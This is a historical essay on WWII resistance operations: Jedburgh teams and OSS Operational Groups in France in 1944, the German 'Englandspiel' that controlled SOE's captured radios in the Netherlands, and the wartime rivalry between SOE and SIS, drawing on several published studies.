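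Most Jedburgh teams went to France late. SHAEF feared that a captured Jedburgh might give away the invasion plan, so it allowed none to leave before the night of the landings. By Lewis's count, 13 of the eventual 93 teams had gone by the end of June and 25 by the end of July. Nearly three-quarters arrived in August or September. Fourteen Operational Groups flew from Algiers between 8 June and 2 September. Eight more, one of which was a single army doctor, flew from England between 31 July and 9 September.

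The 93 Jedburgh teams had about 280 men, and the Operational Groups sent from England had 173. If the groups sent from Algiers were at standard strength, they added about 240. These 700 or so men joined a maquis of at least 50,000, so they could make little difference through numbers alone.

### Team Archibald on the Moselle

Major Arthur Denning (British), Lieutenant François Coste (French) and Master Sergeant Roger Pierre (American) decided to form a team while they were in hospital with training injuries. They landed near Nancy, in eastern France, early on 26 August 1944. Their briefing was based on six-month-old information. Two reception committees of sixty men each met them. Both wanted the weapons, so Denning gave half to each.

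The landing had smashed the team's radio and damaged many of the guns. Another agent in the area told London that the team had arrived, and the first supply drop brought a new radio. Denning and a former Yugoslav captain tried to repair the guns. The band they joined, under a Captain Noel, already had some arms and soon grew to 300 armed men and 250 unarmed.

On 2 September, when the Americans were about 35 kilometres away, Denning drove out to meet them and told a cavalry squadron what he knew of the German positions. He was slightly wounded on the way back. Coste had been hit more seriously, and Denning sent him to a hospital behind the German lines with a driver who was to say the wounded were victims of resistance terrorists.

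Two days later, Denning's force captured an undefended bridge over the Moselle at Charmes by surprise and drove off the town's small garrison. But the US Third Army had run out of petrol and could not reach the bridge, and the maquis did not have enough men and weapons to hold it until an army arrived. The Germans retook the town and blew up the bridge.

Denning later took four companies of maquisards across the river to help the Americans, while Noel formed a mobile force of 800 men to guard the gap between two American armies. Lewis calls the team's help in organising this force invaluable. Denning had brought a link to London, arms and military experience, and he had some authority over men from different groups. But the band he joined was already working under its own leader, Noel, and it lost much of its momentum when de Gaulle's regional military representative called Noel away to Nancy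 for a time.

### Team Jacob in the Vosges

Team Jacob never met the Allied armies. Captains Victor Gough and Maurice Boissarie and Sergeant Ken Seymour landed in the Vosges mountains early on 13 August, and Seymour, the radio operator, hurt his ankle. They found 800 volunteers, but only 50 had weapons. Another 600 had to stay at home and wait.

The Germans captured Seymour four days after the landing. By 26 August the team's radio wasn't working, and the two officers had to send their messages through an SAS party. They asked for a large delivery of arms, but when London attempted one, German troops attacked the reception committee on the dropping ground and inflicted heavy casualties. Boissarie died in a skirmish on 4 September. In the fighting around that time, the maquis lost about 100 men killed and another 100 captured.

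Gough, now alone, rallied 200 maquisards and armed them with the SAS's help. London dropped him another radio, which broke on landing. In his last message, on 18 September, he reported that he had reached a further 800 men, asked for money and another arms drop, and added, "Great difficulty working alone." The Germans captured him within days and executed him in November. Seymour survived a concentration camp.

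Gough and Boissarie found far more volunteers than they could arm. An arms drop could have equipped more of them, but the attempt to deliver one gave the Germans a target. The team had only three men, so its first loss badly weakened it.

### Team Alfred and the Somme bridges

Team Alfred got its first warning to prepare on 9 August and flew to the Oise valley, north of Paris, on the night of the 24th. It reported 5,000 to 6,000 enthusiastic partisans, with only 400 armed in the Compiègne and Clermont area. The team waited for arms at its dropping ground on successive nights. One load fell about fifteen kilometres away, and a communist group collected it.

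On 30 August London asked the team to protect a series of bridges over the Somme from demolition for about four days. The team still had only old rifles and shotguns for its men. Captain L. D. MacDougall set out for Amiens with the radio in a horse-drawn cart. On the way he met an American armoured column, whose staff lent him a vehicle, and then learned that the British had already taken the city. The rest of the team carried out two ambushes, one of which freed thirty American prisoners.

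Briefing officers had told most of the northern teams that a supply drop would take eight days to arrive. Team Alfred had only eight days in the field before the Americans overran its area. Its reports on German movements and defences were useful, but it had almost no chance of arming the partisans it found.

### Operational Group Patrick at Eguzon

Lieutenant Colonel Serge Obolensky's group, codenamed Patrick, had 25 men. Its main task was to save the hydroelectric plant at Eguzon, in central France, which supplied Paris. A Jedburgh team called Hugh had learned that the Germans planned to destroy the plant. The maquis had surrounded it but weren't strong enough to take it, so Hugh asked for airborne troops.

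Patrick landed in mid-August from five aircraft over two nights. The drop damaged the team's radios, so the men used Hugh's. A French regiment loyal to Vichy was guarding the plant alongside the Germans. A communist resistance leader arranged for Obolensky to meet the regiment's commander, Captain Clavel. Obolensky let Clavel believe that he had a large force of paratroops. Clavel said he would side with the Allies if fighting broke out, but warned that the young German commander would not give up without a battle. Obolensky then offered to let the Germans leave unharmed if they did no damage.

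Patrick and about 200 maquisards took up positions a mile away, and the Germans left the next morning. Obolensky put Clavel's men around the machinery and the maquis in two outer rings. Later in August his group and a maquis company prepared an ambush for about 100 Germans but met the leading troops of two divisions instead. They withdrew without loss. The group had only two minor casualties on the whole mission. One man fell from a truck, and a maquisard's gun went off and wounded another in the leg.

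The Germans were already withdrawing from southern France and might soon have left Eguzon anyway, but the bargain mattered because they could have wrecked the plant before leaving. A few Americans in uniform made the threat of a larger force believable, which the maquis could not easily have done alone.

A second group, Lindsey, is harder to credit with saving the plant at La Truyère. Shaver concludes that Lindsey negotiated the German departure, but by his own account the maquis were already negotiating when the 19 Americans arrived. The maquis did tell the garrison that British and American troops were among those surrounding it, so Lindsey's presence may have helped. All 120 Germans surrendered.

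Shaver considers all six groups he studied successful, but says their effect on the campaign is very difficult to judge. After their first task, they received little guidance and often chased false reports of German troops. In a booklet for its own staff, the Office of Strategic Services (1944) credited the groups in France with 461 Germans killed, 467 wounded and 10,021 captured. Shaver puts the losses of 19 groups at seven killed and six wounded. Comparing these figures makes the Americans look more effective than they were, because the German losses include those inflicted by the maquis who fought beside the groups, while the Allied losses exclude maquis casualties.

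### The army study's verdict

Lewis judges the eleven Jedburgh teams that worked ahead of the American 12th Army Group "only marginally successful" in the work they were designed to do behind German lines. One reason was lack of time. Team Arnold had three days before the Americans arrived, and Archibald had nine. Most of the teams complained that they had come too late.

Communications were also poor. At least six of the eleven teams lost the use of their radio, its crystals or their cipher papers during the drop or within the next two weeks. Teams that did get through often felt that nobody in London was acting on their messages. Lewis thinks the London headquarters was receiving more messages than it could handle. That is plausible, but he inferred it largely from complaints in the field because the headquarters' records were still classified.

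The armies had special staffs to work with the resistance, but these staffs could reach the teams only through London. Lewis found just one army request for direct support from the eleven teams, the order to save the Somme bridges. London also sent this order to Team Augustus. That night German troops stopped the team's cart, found three men in civilian clothes with weapons and a radio, and shot all three. Lewis thinks trying to hold the bridges would have been suicidal in any case.

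American commanders made much more use of the French themselves than of the Jedburghs. They valued local guides, and Patton's Third Army used some 15,000 resistance fighters to guard its flank along the Loire. Asked in September how much the resistance had helped him, Patton answered, "Better than expected and less than advertised." The reports of the army's special staffs scarcely mention the Jedburghs.

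### Did the teams unite the resistance?

Jones argues the Jedburghs' greatest success was political, because they turned local resisters into an effective fighting force. A French officer in the team showed that its orders carried de Gaulle's authority, and his British or American colleague showed that the Allies accepted it. Lewis also thinks uniformed Allied soldiers encouraged people to act after years of occupation.

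Events in the north-east lend this some support. Denning got two competing committees to agree to divide the weapons. But the communists who collected team Alfred's arms kept them, and most groups the teams met already had leaders. In the Ardennes, the Jedburgh team Andrew and an earlier Allied mission, codenamed Citronelle, spent a critical week hiding in the forest. When the US V Corps arrived, it found the local resistance well organised, with one group of almost 500 armed men. The approach of the Allied armies had probably done more than either mission to bring those men out.

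The teams that Jones studied could build on SOE's existing circuits, which were strong in central France but weak or absent along the eastern border. The Jedburghs may therefore have achieved more in central France than Lewis's eleven cases suggest. In the later *Freeing France* (2008), Jones puts more weight on decisions made above the teams. He judges the overall success limited and attributes it chiefly to Eisenhower's recognition of de Gaulle's authority over the resistance and his insistence on a French commander. This explanation seems more convincing, since a team could use de Gaulle's authority only if both the Allies and local leaders accepted it.

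### Would earlier teams have done better?

No teams went before June because the invasion plan had to be protected, but that does not explain why the north-east had to wait until August. Members of Teams Benjamin and Bernard, who worked in the Argonne, thought they should have arrived at least two months earlier. London had neglected the region until it was too late to build an organisation there.

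Lewis agrees that teams sent earlier would probably have armed and trained more people, but he thinks they would have found it harder to hold those people back, and that the Germans would have had more time to infiltrate the groups and trace the radios. The Citronelle mission supports his caution. It had been in the Ardennes since April, and on 12 June the Germans attacked its maquis, killed 5 men and captured 140.

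Even a trained team with a working radio could not always prevent a premature rising. Team Aubrey landed east of Paris on 12 August to help an SOE circuit. On 25 August the circuit's organiser, René Dumont-Guillemet, called out his forces without permission. London told him within hours to wait, but he and Captain Godfrey Marchant of Aubrey decided that cancelling the order would cause confusion. Two days later their untrained volunteers tried to set up an ambush and ran into German tanks. Only two of their Bren guns worked, and only the Jedburghs knew how to fire the anti-tank weapons. Marchant estimated that 86 men and women died, and the team's French officer was also killed. The Americans reached the area on 29 August.

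Alfred's members complained more modestly that they could have done something useful if they had left when first alerted, about two weeks earlier. With an eight-day wait for supplies, those two weeks might have been enough to arm some of the partisans before the Americans arrived. Sending teams to the north-east in June would have been much more dangerous, because any force they raised would have had to survive most of the summer without an Allied army nearby.

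## The Netherlands: how German control of captured radios destroyed SOE's networks

In the Netherlands, SOE spent more than a year supplying an organisation that the Germans were running. Using radios and ciphers taken from captured agents, German officers asked London for men and weapons, helped choose the dropping grounds and met the parachutists when they landed. They called this Nordpol ("North Pole"), though Dutch writers usually call it the Englandspiel ("England game"). The operation began in March 1942 and lasted until April 1944, although SOE had stopped sending agents in large numbers by the summer of 1943.

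### Taconis and Lauwers

Thijs Taconis, a saboteur, and Huub Lauwers, his wireless operator, parachuted into the eastern Netherlands on the night of 6 November 1941. Taconis was to form sabotage groups and find weapons for them. SOE had given the two men identical coats, shirts, ties and bags, and the post-war Dutch parliamentary inquiry heard that they looked like twin brothers. Their radio didn't work, and it took two months to find someone who could repair it, a student in Delft. Lauwers first reached London on 3 January 1942.

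By then the Germans already knew about them. According to Loe de Jong's official Dutch history of the war, as summarised in *De kettingreactie in het Englandspiel* (Van Rietschoten, 2011), the two agents were in touch with a Captain van den Berg of the Orde Dienst (OD), an early resistance organisation. In December van den Berg told Ridderhof, an informer for Major Hermann Giskes, what Taconis was planning. Giskes ran counter-espionage in the Netherlands for the Abwehr, German military intelligence. He thought the story so unlikely that he told Ridderhof to go to the North Pole, which gave the operation its name.

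Giskes's code specialist, E. G. May, was meanwhile learning to read the messages. SOE had taken its cipher from SIS, and the Germans had caught several SIS agents since August 1941. One of them, Wim van der Reyden, explained the cipher to May but did not reveal his security check. When he transmitted for the Germans without it, SIS understood the warning and broke off contact.

On the night of 27 February 1942, SOE dropped two containers of weapons and sabotage stores to Taconis, with Ridderhof beside him on the dropping ground. The Germans arrested Lauwers on 6 March and Taconis three days later.

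SOE's instructions allowed a prisoner to give up his cipher and transmit for the enemy, provided he kept his security check secret. Lauwers followed them. His real check was a mistake at every sixteenth letter, but he gave the Germans a false one and used it for seven months. On 12 March he sent three messages under German control. A week later Major Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, replied that another agent was on his way and asked for a reception committee. According to Van Rietschoten, SOE noticed the wrong check, but it reasoned that the Germans would never have supplied the intelligence Lauwers was sending, and it thought the February drop had succeeded.

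### How one captured radio led to the next

The new agent, Nol Baatsen, landed on 27 March. Ridderhof gave him the correct password and took him to two Dutch policemen, Poos and Slagter, who were working for the Germans. Giskes and Joseph Schreieder, his counterpart in the German security police, then told Baatsen that someone in England had betrayed him. Baatsen had just met traitors who knew the password, so this was easy to believe, and he described his orders and instructors in detail. The Germans could use such details to persuade later prisoners that silence was pointless because their captors already knew everything.

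Half a dozen agents who had arrived that spring without a German reception were still free, but London led the Germans to them. On 27 April it ordered Taconis, over Lauwers's radio, to visit a cigar shop in Haarlem and contact an agent known as "Pijl". Schreieder went to Taconis's cell and asked whether he knew the shopkeeper. "Martens, perhaps?" said Taconis. Schreieder looked up the address in the telephone directory and sent Poos there, posing as a resister called Dick.

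Poos met the agent Leo Andringa in the shop, and the next day the police arrested both Andringa and "Pijl", whose real name was Jan de Haas. The Germans told them they had been betrayed too. Andringa admitted that he was due to meet four other agents at a hotel in Utrecht on 1 May. Only two came, and the Germans seized both. A telephone number in one man's diary led them to Han Jordaan, a wireless operator. Jordaan let slip where he expected to meet the last of the four, Henk Sebes. Sebes was arrested on 9 May, the sixth SOE agent captured in less than two weeks as a result of a single message from London.

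Jordaan refused to transmit and kept his check secret. The Germans therefore told London, through Lauwers's radio, that Jordaan had recruited a new operator. When the new man's messages arrived without the check, London told Jordaan to teach him how to use it. The Germans now had a second link with London, and agents who landed over the following year brought them many more:

| Date | New links under German control | Total |
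|---|---|---:|
| March 1942 | Lauwers's radio | 1 |
| May–July 1942 | Jordaan's link, two sets that SOE sent for other operators, and three more from arriving agents | 7 |
| October 1942 | The link of an SIS agent, Niermeyer, and those of four arriving operators | 12 |
| November 1942 | One arriving operator | 13 |
| February 1943 | Three arriving operators | 16 |
| March 1943 | One arriving operator | 17 |
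| May 1943 | One arriving operator | 18 |

The Germans could also use these links to reach people who had never worked with SOE's Dutch agents. Early in 1943 London ordered one of its agents, already a prisoner, to collect intelligence reports from an engineer named Juten in Bergen op Zoom. The Germans sent an informer, Anton van der Waals, in the agent's place. They had made a mistake in deciphering the password, and Juten was suspicious. He demanded that London broadcast a sentence he had chosen. The Germans passed his request to London, and the Dutch radio service there broadcast the sentence on 27 May. The broadcast showed only that van der Waals could get a message to London, not that he was on London's side, but it satisfied Juten. The Germans soon rounded up much of his group.

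Prisoners could sometimes save other agents from capture. In May 1942 London told Andringa to contact George Dessing, another SOE agent. Poos escorted Andringa to meet Dessing at a café, but Andringa whispered a warning to Dessing in the toilets. Dessing got away and eventually returned to England.

### An imaginary secret army

In 1942 SOE and the Dutch authorities in London drew up the Plan for Holland. Organisers and wireless operators were to raise armed groups in 17 districts and keep them ready for an Allied invasion. The Germans captured the chief organiser, George Jambroes, when he landed on the night of 26 June. Giskes told London that Jambroes was finding it hard to get the organisation going, and London sent more people to help him. Nine arrived within one week in October, and the Germans were waiting for all of them.

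Giskes and Schreieder had to invent results. In August 1942 London ordered Taconis, who had been in prison for five months, to blow up the radio masts at Kootwijk, which the German navy used to communicate with submarines in the Atlantic. The Germans had Dutch newspapers report that criminals had carried out an attack and that several were under arrest, and Blizard wanted to give Taconis a medal.

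The Germans found it harder to explain why no agent ever came back to England. When London asked for the man who had supposedly led the Kootwijk attack, they eventually reported that he had been caught in Paris. They claimed that another agent had suffered concussion on landing, begun to recover and then suddenly died. Jambroes himself was due to return in November 1942, so the Germans invented a gunfight in which he was killed. London received this news over his own wireless operator's radio. It could ask its other Dutch stations for confirmation, but Giskes controlled those as well.

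SOE accepted reports of a sabotage organisation that the Germans had invented. Lashmar and Staerck (1998), in *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents*, quote an SOE memo of May 1943 that described the organisation as complete, well equipped and "ready for action", with five groups, 62 cells and about 420 men.

### The escapes and the last message

The Germans held most of the agents in a seminary at Haaren, in the southern Netherlands. Pieter Dourlein, a former sailor who had landed in March 1943, discovered that a naval officer was in the cell below him and tapped out a warning in Morse on the heating pipes. A prison doctor passed the warning on, and it reached the British vice-consul in Geneva through several more people.

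The message was vague, but it added to the unease of Colonel de Bruyne, who ran the Dutch side of the Plan for Holland in London. The agent who had supposedly succeeded Jambroes kept failing to come to England. At the end of May de Bruyne decided to send no more people for the plan, although SOE kept dropping some weapons. On 23 June SIS received a much clearer telegram, reporting that eight of SOE's parachutists were under arrest. SOE investigated, but mainly questioned the source's reliability (Becker and Becker, 2024, *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen*).

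On 29 August 1943 Dourlein and another agent, Ben Ubbink, escaped from Haaren. The Germans quickly told London that both men had changed sides. In October SOE sent two more agents, with orders to report to George van Vliet, a trusted contact in Brussels. Van Vliet was an alias of Ridderhof, the informer whose report had started the affair. Anti-aircraft fire forced the agents' aircraft down near Antwerp, but they still went to meet him.

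Dourlein and Ubbink reached Switzerland in November. Their account prompted a new investigation by SOE, SIS and the security service MI5, and this time London accepted that something was badly wrong. But when the two men reached England on 1 February 1944, their interrogators suspected that the Germans had sent them. The British later locked them up in Brixton Prison and released them only after the Normandy landings. The Dutch government eventually decorated both.

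Early in 1944 the Germans captured a Dutch order telling intelligence agents in the Netherlands to avoid all contact with SOE, and Giskes realised that the deception was over. On 1 April he sent London a message in English over one of the captured radios. He addressed the heads of the Dutch section as a trading firm and complained that they were trying to do business without him after their "long and successful co-operation". He promised to receive any future visitors with the same care as before.

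### Counting the losses

Published counts of captured agents range from about 40 to 54, and some lists of those involved are longer. Becker and Becker count 51 SOE agents captured by the Germans. Lashmar and Staerck, using SOE files released in 1998, report that SOE had sent 56 agents by October 1943, the Germans met 43 of them on arrival, and only eight of the 56 survived.

These figures are consistent. Van Rietschoten names 43 people whom the Germans seized on landing, including Trix Terwindt, who was working for MI9, the British escape service. Eight others, including Taconis and Lauwers, landed safely and were caught later, which makes 51 captured. Four survived: Lauwers, Dourlein, Ubbink and Terwindt. The other 47 died, as did Jan Molenaar, who was badly hurt on landing and took poison before he could be captured. That makes 48 deaths, the same as 56 minus eight.

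The Germans killed 36 of the prisoners at Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944. Nobody knows exactly where or how some of the others died. Higher totals, such as 54 captured and 50 dead, probably include SIS agents held with them. Van Rietschoten compares lists of 61 and 73 names, which differ because their compilers also included SIS agents and others connected with the affair.

Lashmar and Staerck say the Germans controlled 18 radio channels by April 1943. Van Rietschoten also gives 18, but the last operator did not land until May, so 17 is more likely for April. The Germans didn't necessarily use all the channels at once.

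The weight of the captured arms is much less certain. Some accounts put it at hundreds of tons, which looks high, since even France had received less than 200 tons by the end of June 1943. The Germans collected nearly all the arms dropped. They also shot down 11 or 12 RAF aircraft on these missions, often letting the crews make their drops and then attacking them on the way home.

De Jong writes that, besides the agents, hundreds of people died as a less direct result of the game. After the war a Dutch court sentenced Van der Waals to death, holding him responsible for the arrest of 83 resisters.

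### Shorter wireless games in France

The Germans also used captured radios to deceive SOE's F section in France, but for less time and in only part of the country. Josef Goetz, the wireless expert of the German security service in Paris, first tried it in April 1943, but London realised the messages were fake. He had more success that summer, after the Germans had captured several radios and begun to break up Prosper, F section's largest circuit.

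The first message that Goetz sent in the name of Gilbert Norman, one of the captured wireless operators, lacked Norman's true check. London replied by scolding Norman for forgetting it and telling him to be more careful, which alerted the Germans that the check existed. The Dutch section had made almost the same mistake a year before with Jordaan's imaginary assistant. The Germans used another operator's set to invent a circuit called Archdeacon, to which SOE sent fifteen large arms drops and six agents.

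In February 1944 F section sent France Antelme, one of its best organisers, to a reception that the Germans had arranged over a captured radio. He landed with his wireless operator, Lionel Lee, and a courier, Madeleine Damerment, and the Germans seized all three. Antelme had too strong a personality to imitate, so the Germans reported that a container had fractured his skull. They then sent medical bulletins and, at the end of April, reported his death.

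Lee had told the Germans to put his security checks in the wrong places. His messages began on 24 March, and Gerry Morel, a senior officer in F section, thought they sounded odd. In mid-April he asked SOE's signals staff to recheck them. The staff had marked every message as having the correct check, and now found that they had been wrong. F section concluded that the Germans controlled the radio it had used to arrange Antelme's reception, and probably had for some time.

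The section wanted to keep sending to it because the Germans might leave other circuits in the area alone while they were busy with the false ones. At about this time, the section was building up circuits in Normandy between the places where the Germans were running bogus reception committees. SOE's security and intelligence staff objected, and the traffic soon stopped.

SOE lost about 18 or 19 agents to the German radio games in France, along with the French people who had helped them. But F section had dozens of radios elsewhere and agents who could travel to England and report in person. Within three days of Norman's arrest, another agent had told London that he was missing. In the Netherlands, SOE had almost nobody outside Giskes's control who could warn London.

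### Why London did not notice

In 1949 the British Foreign Office tried to explain the missing checks to Leendert Donker, the chairman of the Dutch parliamentary inquiry. According to Becker and Becker, it said that bad reception had garbled many messages, so staff often could not tell whether a check was there. It also said that agents found the system confusing and forgot to use it, and that SOE had learned in other countries that a missing check did not prove capture.

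Accidental errors were common in SOE's genuine traffic. But Lauwers told the inquiry that his instructors had strongly emphasized the checks, and SIS had understood the same warning from Van der Reyden. Bad reception also can't explain the case of Jordaan's supposed recruit, because London noticed that his check was missing and assumed he didn't know how to use it. The clerks had done their job, but the section failed to act properly on what they found.

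Another missed warning is easier to excuse. Lauwers tried to slip the word "caught", split into the groups CAU and GHT, into the meaningless letters that operators added to a message. A clerk had no reason to read those letters, though the warning seems obvious now.

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later described a different clue. Genuine operators made enciphering mistakes because they worked in cold rooms, in a hurry and afraid of arrest, but the operators in the Netherlands made none. Marks reasoned that someone was doing the work calmly at a desk, which suggested a German cryptographer. If, for illustration, one genuine message in ten contained a coding error, the chance of receiving fifty in a row without one would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200. Marks's account is compatible with the Foreign Office's explanation, because bad reception could garble even a perfectly enciphered message.

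Marks also recalled testing one operator with a message deliberately scrambled so badly that an ordinary agent could not have deciphered it. The operator answered it anyway, presumably with the help of a German expert. In another incident, a British operator signed off with "HH", for "Heil Hitler", and the station in the Netherlands automatically replied "HH". Marks said that he reported his suspicions in January 1943 and that his superior told him not to discuss them.

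This account rests largely on Leo Marks's memoir, *Between Silk and Cyanide* (1998), and he had an obvious interest in showing that he had been right. His argument is sound, but it is hard to know how clearly he made it at the time. The SOE files give some support to his general account. SOE's post-mortem, quoted by Lashmar and Staerck, found that serious doubts had arisen as early as July 1942 and that the head of the Dutch section had ignored them. It criticised the staff for failing "to test suspicions".

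Ambition helps to explain why SOE's Dutch section failed to recognise that the Germans controlled its radios. SOE was a new organisation with powerful enemies in London, including SIS, and its existence was twice in danger. It only narrowly survived when the truth about the Netherlands came out at the end of 1943. Becker and Becker describe the pressure on it to produce results as extraordinary. According to the economist Van der Mandele, until March 1943 it had little to boast of except its secret armies in France and its sabotage of the heavy-water plant in Norway. A Dutch secret army was therefore valuable to SOE. This gave the Dutch section a motive for wishful thinking, though there is no direct proof that anyone hid evidence to protect SOE.

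SOE's organisation made wishful thinking easier. The officers who sent the agents also decided whether to believe their messages. SOE's security staff later wrote that such officers were naturally unwilling to regard an agent as lost, particularly one they knew and liked. In France, a re-examination by the signals staff exposed the false messages within about three weeks, and people outside F section pressed for the traffic to stop. The Dutch section needed the same kind of outside check in 1942. Secrecy between the sections also did harm. By the autumn of 1943 doubts about the Netherlands were spreading in London, but F section, which was making similar mistakes, was not supposed to hear of them.

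### Was it betrayal or a British deception?

Many Dutch people found it hard to believe that mere incompetence could have gone on for so long. Some suspected Seymour Bingham, Blizard's successor as head of the Dutch section. Dourlein and Ubbink also thought he was a traitor. But Schreieder had told prisoners that Bingham was working for the Germans, and admitted after the war that this was a trick to break their resistance. The parliamentary inquiry found serious mistakes but no treason.

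Wolters (2003), in *Dossier Nordpol. Het Englandspiel onder de loep*, argues that the British realised Lauwers was a prisoner and used his radio to deceive the Germans, without telling SOE's Dutch section. He believes they sent agents to prepare for an invasion that was not coming in order to keep German troops in the west, away from the Russian front. Van Rietschoten notes that De Jong rejected the idea of any such plan and blamed gross incompetence.

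The British did use double agents and false invasion plans elsewhere, and their handling of the evidence has encouraged suspicion. Much of SOE's archive disappeared in clear-outs and a fire, and the Foreign Office chose and briefed the witnesses whom Donker met in London, so the inquiry's verdict is weaker evidence than it looks. Even so, Becker and Becker find that Wolters bases his theory on no established fact and disregards evidence against it. A senior Foreign Office official, speaking privately and with no need to persuade the public, thought stupidity, laziness or carelessness the least unlikely explanation. The historian M. R. D. Foot concluded that the affair "just happened", according to Englandspiel.eu's *The Game*.

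F section's experience also counts against the theory. When it decided in 1944 to exploit a radio it knew the Germans controlled, surviving minutes record its officers' discussion. Nobody has found similar evidence of a decision to sacrifice agents in the Netherlands. Other sections also ignored signs of captured radios, as Van der Mandele points out, so the Dutch section's failure to heed them does not need a special explanation such as treason.

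### What the Germans actually wrecked

The Germans destroyed SOE's organisation in the Netherlands before much of it had been built. Most of the groups that London believed it had lost in 1943 had never existed. The actual losses were the agents, the people whose addresses they carried, and resisters whom London tried to contact through them.

One of these was Koos Vorrink, a leading social democrat. An agent who landed in July 1942 carried a small photograph meant for Vorrink, which gave the Germans a way to approach him. At the beginning of April 1943 they arrested him and the entire National Committee, a group of political figures in the resistance. For people like Vorrink and Juten, contact with London was more dangerous than having no sponsor.

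Much of the Dutch resistance did not depend on parachute drops or instructions from London, so the Englandspiel could not stop it. The LO, a national organisation that helped people in hiding, needed addresses, ration cards and identity papers, and Dutch people lent it much of its money. The KP, or fighting squads, raided offices to get the cards and papers. In late April and May 1943, while the Germans controlled SOE's radios in the country, strikes broke out across much of the Netherlands after the Germans ordered former Dutch soldiers back into captivity.

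German control of the radios helped keep the resistance short of weapons, but it was only one cause. The Netherlands was flat and crowded, with few forests and no mountains where armed bands could hide, and it had no border with a neutral country. The RAF also had few aircraft to spare, and France had a higher priority. If the Germans had not controlled the radios, the Dutch might have had some well-armed sabotage teams by 1943, but probably not a large secret army. The Germans also learned little about Allied strategy from the deception and, according to the parliamentary inquiry, nothing about the invasion of Western Europe.

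### Weapons for the Dutch in 1944 and 1945

In March 1944 the Dutch government in exile set up a new office, the Bureau Bijzondere Opdrachten (BBO), to train agents and send them to armed resistance groups. Hooiveld (2025), in *Special Forces in een tuinstad*, dates the BBO's first direct contact with the resistance to between spring and July of that year. The Dutch received large quantities of arms only after the BBO was set up, mostly from September 1944, when Allied troops reached the south of the country and the armed groups merged into a national force, the Binnenlandse Strijdkrachten.

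Distrust lasted into that month, and the British airborne troops who landed at Arnhem had orders not to cooperate with the local resistance. Some historians think that an armed Dutch resistance might have made an important difference to the battle. This is hard to judge, because the defenders had to hold off German armour, which lightly armed groups elsewhere had seldom managed. Resisters could more easily have supplied the information and communications that the British badly needed, but this mainly required the British to trust them.

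Hooiveld compares what the new agents achieved in two provinces. In South Holland, which includes Rotterdam and The Hague, the BBO used many agents and dropped large amounts of arms and sabotage supplies. The resistance there carried out an impressive series of sabotage attacks, but Allied troops entered only after the German surrender, and most of the armed men never went into action. Hooiveld thinks far fewer agents and weapons could have achieved the same result.

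Overijssel, in the east, had fewer agents than South Holland, but they armed, trained and organised large numbers of people across the province. When the Allies fought their way through in the spring of 1945, these groups disrupted German railways and telephones, guided the advancing troops, joined in the fighting and guarded important sites. The groups suffered proportionally fewer losses than those in South Holland. Hooiveld rates the agents in Overijssel as very effective and those in South Holland as only moderately so, even though South Holland received more outside help.

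## Britain: the rivalry between SOE and SIS

The disaster in the Netherlands nearly put an end to SOE. SIS, the older secret service, hoped to take SOE over, and the two had been quarrelling about radios, transport and agents since 1940. Bomber Command also objected to SOE because it used up aircraft. These disputes helped determine how many weapons resistance movements received, and when.

### Why sabotage and intelligence got in each other's way

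An SIS agent watching a harbour was useful only as long as nobody noticed him. He needed an ordinary job, a hidden radio and no police interest in his street. An SOE agent in the same town might want to sink one of the ships. If he succeeded, the Germans would search houses, check papers and send out radio-detection vans, and they might well find the SIS agent before they found the saboteur.

Clashes between SOE and SIS were a serious problem in Norway. The Royal Navy pressed SIS for reports on German warships along the coast, and SIS sent about 200 agents there during the war. Twenty-six of its radio agents in the country died. Coldspur's *The Airmen Who Died Twice*, a study on an independent historian's blog, describes several clashes with SOE and explains that Norway had too few people for separate networks to stay apart. The two services could endanger each other by using the same coast,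 even before any sabotage. In April 1942 both made mistakes over landings at the coastal village of Telavåg, where two Gestapo officers died and the Germans took savage reprisals.

SIS could also argue that its work had great military value and needed little transport. French agents had supplied much of the intelligence for the Normandy landings, and they needed only a small weight of stores. Between September 1944 and April 1945, aircraft took 4,634 containers to the Netherlands for SOE and 137 for SIS.

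### SIS and SOE's radios

SOE had grown partly out of Section D of SIS. According to Mackenzie, in *History of the Special Operations Executive*, a secret official history finished in 1948, Sir Stewart Menzies, the head of SIS, accepted the creation of SOE because he wrongly believed that he would keep administrative control of Section D. On 15 September 1940 the two services made an agreement that left SIS with a good deal of power:

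| Subject | What the agreement said |
|---|---|
| Wireless | SIS would handle SOE's messages and could reject any of them |
| Intelligence | SOE had to give SIS whatever it learned before circulating it, even among its own staff |
| Recruitment | SOE could look for agents but needed SIS's consent to go further |
| Projects and transport | Disputes about priority would go to "higher authority" |

The last rule was little use to an officer who needed a boat or an aircraft, because the lowest bodies with authority over both SOE and SIS were the chiefs of staff and the War Cabinet's Defence Committee, which could hardly settle every quarrel about transport.

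Mackenzie considers the other rules reasonable for someone who wanted a single, secure secret service. But ministers had also told SOE to grow. In the autumn of 1940 it had no agents in France, Belgium, the Netherlands or Norway, yet the chiefs of staff gave it tasks from Norway to the Middle East. By April 1941 SOE had 300 to 400 students in its schools, more than SIS was prepared to receive radio signals from. Gregory's *Communicating with the European Resistance*, a study of SOE's wireless stations, reports that SIS claimed the right to limit the number of agents SOE sent abroad, arguing that its receiving stations could not cope with many more and that a large increase would endanger security.

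The shortage of trained radio operators was at least partly real. SIS had set up its own radio section only in 1938, so it had about two years' experience when it took on SOE's traffic. The online archive History Commons describes a file of letters about the vast increase in radio traffic that SOE's growth caused and about having too few operators to handle it.

SOE thought SIS was also obstructing it. An internal investigation found that SIS took four days to deliver telegrams from SOE's missions in the Balkans and the Middle East, although SOE had marked them as top priority. If a request for a parachute drop in France had taken that long, the resistance group that sent it could have lost more than a quarter of the moonlit fortnight in which most drops took place. SOE also disliked Menzies's power to reject messages, which it called an "inquisitive censorship" of everything it did.

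In February 1942 Menzies agreed to hand over the traffic. He kept the right to cut back any SOE channel that interfered with his own, and SOE had to consult him before carrying messages for the representatives of any Allied power. SOE accepted these terms on 27 March and took over on 1 June.

By then the two services had quarrelled about SOE's first station, at Grendon Underwood in Buckinghamshire. Richard Gambier-Parry, who ran SIS's radio section, protested in April that he had only just heard of the plan. His objection had a technical basis, because the site was ten miles from one of his most important receivers and both services used the same band of frequencies. But as Gregory points out, Gambier-Parry had suggested the site himself. SIS eventually gave way.

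SOE built an office with 18 operating positions at the new station, but soon needed more room, and within six months of the handover it began work on another station with 40. Its signals staff in England grew from about 250 in the spring of 1942 to 1,220 two years later. SIS would probably not have expanded so quickly to help a rival. Deliveries usually began with a radio message, so SOE could hardly have supplied France on the scale of 1944 if SIS had still limited the number of operators SOE could send.

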